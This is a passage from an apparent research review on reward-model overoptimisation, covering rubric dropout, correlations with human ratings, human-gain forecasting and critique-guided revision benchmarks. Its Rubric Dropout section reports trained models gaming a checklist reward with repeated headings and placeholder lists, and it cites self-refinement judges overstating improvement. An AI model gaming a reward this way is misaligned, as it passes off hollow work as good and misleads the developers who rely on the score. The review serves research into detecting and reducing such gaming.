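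Raychev and colleagues describe the fall in gold rating, from 803 at step 320 to 502 at the end, as divergence between guide and reference. They caution that it doesn't establish a decline in quality for human readers or identify a cause. The size of the fall is also uncertain, because step 320 had the highest gold rating of all the recorded steps and some of its points are probably luck. The rating also changed by 75 points over the last ten steps, from 577 to 502, but fluctuations of that size are too small to explain a fall of 301.

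The fall was also unusually large. In eight matched comparisons, language models guided by a reasoning judge lost an average of 130 points between their peak and final ratings, compared with 60 points for those guided by a judge that gave only verdicts. More capable language models tended to peak sooner under the reasoning judge. The two smallest peaked near the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter model at about step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter model at about step 130.

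Stronger optimization sometimes helped. With a verdict-only judge as guide, reducing the weight of the penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1122. The guides were trained on the gold judge's labels, which probably made high gold ratings easier to reach. Coste and colleagues' ensembles had the same advantage.

The gold judge could miss faults as well. In one setting with a verdict-only guide, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated point in training began with the same line. A reader of ten stories would notice this at once, but a judge that compares two stories for one prompt can't detect an opening repeated across prompts. The gold judge also gave only verdicts, so it may have shared preferences with the verdict-only guides, which usually produced the higher gold ratings. A larger Qwen3 model that compared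 the two kinds of result chose the stories from verdict-only guidance in 42 of 80 pairs, close to an even split.

### Two judges using the same checklist

Most of these comparisons are hard to interpret because the scores are in different units. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, avoid this by having two judges mark the same answers against the same checklists. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini decided which checklist items each answer satisfied, and the reward was the weighted share of those items. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked answers to a separate benchmark.

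HealthBench-Hard is a set of 1,000 medical prompts with checklists written by physicians. The 8-billion-parameter model's scores on it from both the guide and the outside judge rose at first. The outside judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, averaging 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the guide's score for the same answers kept rising and reached 72%. On the training questions, the guide's score averaged 98% over those last 200 steps, so someone looking only at the training reward would have thought the answers were nearly perfect.

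The decline was much steeper in science. The outside score on ResearchQA, a set of research questions, peaked at 67.5% and fell to about 46% by step 600. Late in training, every science answer reached the length limit, and many consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. Such an answer can satisfy an item like "well organised" regardless of its content.

Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in a judge would shift its whole curve up or down, so it couldn't make one curve fall while the other rose. A bias that depends on style could do so, if Claude penalized the headings more than they deserved. That is less likely to be the whole explanation because GPT-4o-mini credited many items that Claude rejected and seldom did the reverse, and because most people would consider repeated placeholder lists a fault.

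### Changing the guide during training

One remedy is to make the guide harder to exploit. In rubric dropout, each training step ignores a random share of the checklist, with the same items missing for every answer to a prompt so that the rewards remain comparable. A shortcut that satisfies only one item then earns nothing on the steps that leave the item out. These are the outside judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter models:

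| Benchmark and share of items dropped | Highest score | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard, none | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| HealthBench-Hard, about 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% |
| HealthBench-Hard, about 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| ResearchQA, none | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| ResearchQA, about 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| ResearchQA, about 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout had little effect on the peak score, but it reduced the later decline. Even with half of the items dropped at each step, the ResearchQA score ended about 16 points below its peak. Each setting had only one run, and smaller models benefited less consistently.

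Checklists often contain several items that check for nearly the same thing, so if one is dropped, the others still reward the same shortcut. If three near-copies each have an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar items as a group raises that to 50%, and this version beat ordinary dropout in both subjects and at all three model sizes. Giving more weight to the items that best separated good answers from bad ones made results worse. On HealthBench-Hard, it lowered the late average to 27.0%, below that of unmodified training.

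Dropout scores an answer on a random half of the checklist items, but all the scores still come from one guide, GPT-4o-mini, so dropout can't correct a mistake that the guide makes on every item. If the guide gives credit for confident but false medical claims throughout a checklist, those claims will also raise the score on any random half of the items.

Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have achieved most of the benefit of dropout. On HealthBench-Hard, its score at that point was within 0.3 points of the best dropout run. But the guide's score doesn't show where the peak is, so finding it requires an outside judge during training, and Claude cost about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. Once the outside judge has been used to choose the stopping point, its score is no longer an independent check on the answers. That score is also the highest of about 30 noisy measurements,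 so a fair estimate of the gain needs new prompts and, ideally, a third scorer.

The gains that held up best under a second scorer came from methods that stopped early. Li and colleagues used two rounds of revision, and Lumer and colleagues tried seven prompts. These results do not establish that light optimisation is safe, because the second scorers were either closely related to the reward model that guided the improvements or scored very few answers. Neither group continued until the outside score fell, as the training experiments did, so it is unknown how much further their methods could go.

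## Checks against human ratings, correct answers and other judges

Reward models can agree because they share an error, so the remaining check is to compare their scores with human ratings or known correct answers. Both are harder to obtain than a second reward model's scores, so studies that use them tend to be small or to cover tasks such as maths, where a program can mark the answers.

### Human ratings of similar answers

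An original answer and its revision are often about equally good, and people may disagree about which is better. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested reward models on answers of this kind. They took 50 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations, such as one for a two-sentence advert for a car-cleaning service. For each request they selected 15 answers from language models and collected 25 human ratings of every answer, on a scale from 1 to 5. Six open reward models scored the same 750 answers. These are the Spearman correlations between their scores and the average human rating:

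| Reward model | All 750 answers | 598 answers of similar quality |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Nvidia Nemotron 70B | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.21 |

The last column leaves out answers with unusually high or low ratings. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.33 means that a reward model gives the higher score to the better-rated of two answers 61% of the time. At a correlation of 0.21, it does so 57% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

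Jiang and colleagues also measured how predictable each answer was to 56 language models not trained to score answers. This measure had an average correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings, slightly higher than the reward models' average.

Much of the drop from 0.33 to 0.21 probably occurs because the remaining answers differ less in quality. This lowers any scorer's correlation with quality, because its errors stay the same size while the differences it has to detect shrink. If the human ratings were normally distributed, removing the top and bottom tenth would by itself lower a correlation of 0.33 to about 0.23. The reward models may therefore be no worse at judging similar answers than their overall record suggests, but the lower figure is still the relevant one for scoring small revisions.

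The correlations also seem to pool answers to all 50 requests, so each reward model's arbitrary constants could have lowered them. A second experiment avoids this problem. For each request, 25 people compared each of ten pairs of answers, and Jiang and colleagues correlated their preferences with the difference between the two answers' scores, which is calculated the same way as a benefit score. These correlations also fell when only pairs that people considered similar were included.

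The evidence on disagreement is less clear. Jiang and colleagues ranked the answers by the entropy of their ratings, which is high when raters spread their votes evenly over the scale. The reward models' average correlation was 0.29 on the 120 most disputed answers, 0.18 on the top 60 and close to zero on the top 30. They report that other measures of disagreement gave consistent results, but when they ranked answers by the share of raters who hadn't chosen the most common rating, the correlation stayed between 0.32 and 0.38 at all three group sizes. The standard error with only 30 answers is also nearly 0.2.

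A reward model's scores may correlate poorly with human ratings on disputed answers because the raters themselves disagree. If half the raters want a playful slogan and half want a plain one, a single score can't match both groups' ratings. When two reward models both show a large gain in such a case, their scores may reflect the same preference, which many people don't share.

### Forecasting the human gain

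A correlation with human ratings doesn't directly show how much people will gain when a reward model selects the answers. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) tries to forecast that gain from a small set of answers that several people have rated.

They start with a fixed set of answers and give each one a weight proportional to e^(t × score), where t is at least zero. At t = 0 all answers count equally, and as t rises, high-scoring answers count for more. The strength of this shift is d, its KL divergence from equal weights. The human gain is the weighted average of the human ratings minus their ordinary average, and for small d it is approximately

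gain = A√d + Bd.

The first-order term, A√d, reflects how closely the scores follow the ratings. A is √2 times the correlation between score and rating, multiplied by the standard deviation of the ratings. The second-order term, Bd, corrects for a relationship that changes among the high-scoring answers. If Z is the score in standard deviations from its mean and J is the rating minus its mean, then

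B = E[JZ²] − (2/3) × E[JZ] × E[Z³].

The first part is negative when answers with extreme scores, high or low, tend to have below-average ratings. The second part adjusts for skewed scores. If A is positive and B is negative, the human gain starts to level off sooner than A alone would predict.

B is zero when scores and ratings are jointly normal, as in the three-part model, so a negative B is one sign that the model's assumptions have failed. The formula has the same shape as the curve Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n, with A in place of their α and B in place of −β, but its coefficients come from human ratings and are available before any optimisation.

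Choi and colleagues tested the formula on SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries. Three experts and five crowd workers had rated each summary on four qualities. With d fixed at 0.10, selection by three reward models raised the average human rating by these amounts:

| Human rating | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | ArmoRM | OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.080 | 0.077 | 0.063 |
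| Consistency | 0.067 | 0.058 | 0.045 |
| Fluency | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.033 |
| Relevance | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.059 |

All the gains are measured in human-rating units at the same selection strength, so the reward models' scales don't need to be compared. All three models improved all four qualities. Skywork gave the largest gain on three of them and ArmoRM on fluency, though some of the differences are tiny.

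For consistency under Skywork, A was 0.272 and B was −0.199. At d = 0.10, the first term adds 0.086 and the second subtracts 0.020. The total of 0.066 is close to the 0.067 in the table, although the coefficients come from all 1,600 summaries. B was clearly negative in 11 of the 12 combinations of reward model and quality. The exception was Skywork on coherence, where B was indistinguishable from zero.

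For the actual forecasts, Choi and colleagues estimated the coefficients from 480 summaries and predicted the gain on the other 1,120, repeating this with 50 random splits:

| Reward model | Average gain | Average error using A alone | Average error using A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 0.067 | 0.0155 | 0.0113 |
| ArmoRM | 0.065 | 0.0136 | 0.0105 |
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 0.050 | 0.0151 | 0.0113 |

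Including B cut the error by about a quarter. The remaining error was 16% to 23% of the gain, which is small enough to tell a useful reward model from a useless one but too large to rank these three.

The main limit is that Choi and colleagues checked the formula only for gentle selection, mostly up to d = 0.10, and best-of-2 already has a d of about 0.19. For Skywork on consistency, the formula would put the curve's peak far outside the tested range, at a d of about 0.47, between best-of-3 and best-of-4. Choi and colleagues also warn that a negative B doesn't predict a decline.

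The weights also apply to all 1,600 summaries together, so selection can favour summaries of particular articles, which best-of-n can't do. The random splits put some summaries of the same article on both sides, which probably made the forecasts easier. SummEval may also have been in the reward models' training data.

The method needs at least two ratings of each answer, and noisy ratings make B unreliable. When Choi and colleagues added enough random errors to the human ratings, including B made the forecasts worse. Collecting the second ratings takes modest extra work. An analyst who already has one rating for each of 300 answers needs 300 more, and can use the same ratings to test any number of reward models.

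### Revisions guided by critiques

When a language model writes the feedback for a revision, its opinion of the result can be compared with an independent measure. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. One language model edited essays over several rounds, while a second, the judge, gave it feedback and a score. The judge's scores diverged from people's scores and overstated the improvement. The size of this divergence depended on the size of the models and on how much of the earlier conversation the editor and the judge both saw.

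Maths and programming answers are easier to check than those essays, which people had to read. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces JETTS, a benchmark that measures how much language-model judges help other models at maths, programming and following instructions. In its revision test, a model writes an answer, a judge criticises it, and the model revises it up to nine times. The judge then picks the best version.

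Zhou and colleagues compare the result with the model's default answer, which it writes by taking the most probable token at each step, and with best-of-10 without critiques, where the same judge chooses. They divide the performance after revision by the better of these two scores, so a ratio above 1 means that revising with critiques beat both simpler methods.

All six judges that could write critiques had average ratios below 1, from 0.941 to 0.996. None had a ratio above 1 in any of the three categories, and the losses were largest in instruction-following, at up to 10%. Revision sometimes beat the default answer or best-of-10, but it never meaningfully beat both on the same dataset.

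This is a demanding standard because a revision can improve on the original and still be worse than best-of-10. But a random version from the revision process was, on average, only about as good as the default answer, so most of the rewriting seems to have achieved little. With Llama 3.1 8B as the writer, the judges most often chose the unrevised answer as the final version.

Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 of the revisions to find out why. Some critiques gave a wrong answer a high score because it was easy to follow, so the writer had no reason to correct it. Others criticised minor points of style in a correct answer, and revising the answer sometimes made it wrong. A reward model that rewards clear presentation could score such a revision above the original, even though it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

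The judges and writers in JETTS date from 2024 or earlier, and current models would probably write better critiques, so the result is weak evidence about revision today. The same comparison with the default answer and best-of-10 would still be worth running.

### When the measure of success is another model

JETTS also tests judges and reward models on choosing from ten answers without any revision. Its measure of helpfulness is

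(performance with the judge − default performance) / (best possible performance − default performance).

A value of 1 means the judge always chose the best available answer, and 0 means its choices were no better than the default answers. The best of the three reward models scored 0.113, so it achieved about a ninth of the possible improvement. Choosing at random scored −0.193, because the sampled answers tended to be worse than the default ones.

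Nearly all the judges and reward models helped most with instruction-following, helped less with maths, and usually made programming results worse than the default. On MBPP+, the programming set where Gui and colleagues also found selection going wrong, the judges' average helpfulness was negative with all three ways of asking for a judgment. Agreement among several scorers is therefore weak evidence that a revised program is better, and running the program's tests is a much better check.

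The instruction-following category consists of two datasets. The judges helped on average on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo decides whether an answer is good, but not on IFEval, where a program checks whether the answer obeys the instructions. This may partly reflect the tasks, since a judge can easily overlook a broken rule about word count. But the judges and GPT-4 Turbo may also favor the same features of an answer, in which case some of the apparent improvement in instruction-following reflects this shared preference.

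For maths problems with a single short answer, an even simpler check is to sample several solutions and take the most common final answer. None of the judges reliably beat this majority vote.

### Correct answers that are hard to use

Checking correctness isn't always enough, because two correct answers can differ in usefulness. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, study reasoning traces, the working a language model writes before its final answer. They show a much weaker model the first part of a trace, ask it to finish the problem, and repeat this with longer and longer parts. They call the weaker model's average accuracy the trace's "transfer utility".

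The dataset contains 84,396 traces from 12 open models, on competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions. This test used only problems that all 12 models had solved, so differences in transfer utility don't come from wrong final answers. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model overall, at 81%, but its traces ranked 11th for transfer utility. Across the 12 models, accuracy and transfer utility correlated at −0.39. Rankings were similar with different weak models, so the result doesn't seem to depend on which weak model is used.

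Roytburg and colleagues also report that scores from open reward models had little connection with transfer utility. Developers usually train reward models on finished answers for people rather than on reasoning written for a weaker model, so this isn't necessarily an error in the models. But if a revision is meant to make an explanation easier to follow, higher scores from several reward models wouldn't establish that it succeeded. A direct test would give both versions to the intended readers and compare how many can solve the problem with each.

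### Language-model judges as outside scorers

General-purpose language models often replace human raters. If the language model comes from a different developer than the guide scorer and the model that wrote the answers, it may catch errors that a related reward model misses, as PaLM 2 did for the ensembles in the matched-seed experiments.

Such judges don't always agree with people better than reward models do. In the experiment with 750 answers, Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate overall quality, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with the human average, close to the best reward model's 0.46. When they asked it to rate helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty instead, the correlation was 0.33. This difference of 0.10 from changing the instructions is larger than the gap between several of the reward models. Like the reward models, GPT-4o did worse on answers of similar quality,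 where its correlations were 0.28 and 0.18.

Choi and colleagues had more encouraging results with Qwen2.5-32B as the judge. At d = 0.10, selecting SummEval summaries by its scores raised the human ratings by 0.082 on average, compared with 0.067 for the Skywork model. But the judge had the advantage of separate instructions for each of the four qualities and scores averaged over five runs, while Skywork gave each summary one general score.

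JETTS suggests that small judges are a poor choice for this job. The two best 70-billion-parameter judges scored 0.177 and 0.171 for helpfulness, higher than the best reward model. The five judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between −0.149 and 0.039, so the default answer was often as good as the one they chose.

The judges usually did better when they compared two answers than when they rated one at a time, partly because single ratings were too generous. Some judges gave all ten answers to a prompt the same high mark, which would make every benefit score zero. Comparing pairs avoids this, but ranking ten answers takes 45 comparisons instead of ten ratings. An original and its revision make only one pair, so comparing them takes little extra work.

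Using a judge from a different developer doesn't guarantee different preferences. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most of the answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". Over 100 open-ended requests, answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, on a measure where unrelated answers score 0.1 to 0.2. Models that write such similar answers may also prefer the same kinds of answers when they act as judges, though this experiment didn't test that. A judge from another model family is probably most useful for screening many revisions cheaply, with people rating a random sample to check its scores.

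### Benchmark accuracy and results after training

JETTS gives one reason to doubt that a reward model's benchmark score shows whether its gains can be trusted. On RewardBench, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Critic judge was only about 4 percentage points less accurate than the 70-billion-parameter version. But when the judges chose from ten answers, the smaller one's helpfulness was 0.039, compared with 0.177 for the larger one. Zhou and colleagues suggest that RewardBench is easier because its pairs usually come from different language models, so a judge can often find the better answer by its style. Ten answers from the same model offer fewer such clues.

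*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations, tested reward models more directly by training language models with several of them and having people vote on the resulting answers. A reward model's accuracy on pairs of answers that people had compared predicted those votes better than its accuracy on questions with checkable answers. This makes sense, since the voters were also expressing preferences, but a benchmark that predicts votes well could still miss errors that voters don't notice.

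In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (2025), Kim, Kang and colleagues found that existing reward model benchmarks correlated only weakly with the performance of language models after optimisation. They recommend comparing right and wrong answers that differ as little as possible in other respects, using several comparisons per prompt, and taking answers from many language models.

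Even an accurate measure of the reward model can't fully predict the result, because the training method matters too. Choi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 968 pairs of answers, each containing the answers Skywork scored highest and lowest out of eight candidates. They then measured gains with the OpenAssistant model as an outside scorer. For the same d, the trained model's preferences among a fixed set of answers produced a gain of 0.021, half the 0.042 produced by weighting the answers directly by Skywork's scores.

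The forecast using A and B was off by 0.017 on average, almost as much as the 0.021 error from predicting no gain. The test is only a rough guide to ordinary training, because no people rated these answers and no new ones were generated. Still, it suggests that a developer who needs to know how much training helped should have people compare answers from before and after training, because neither a benchmark score nor a forecast from the untrained model's answers was a reliable substitute.
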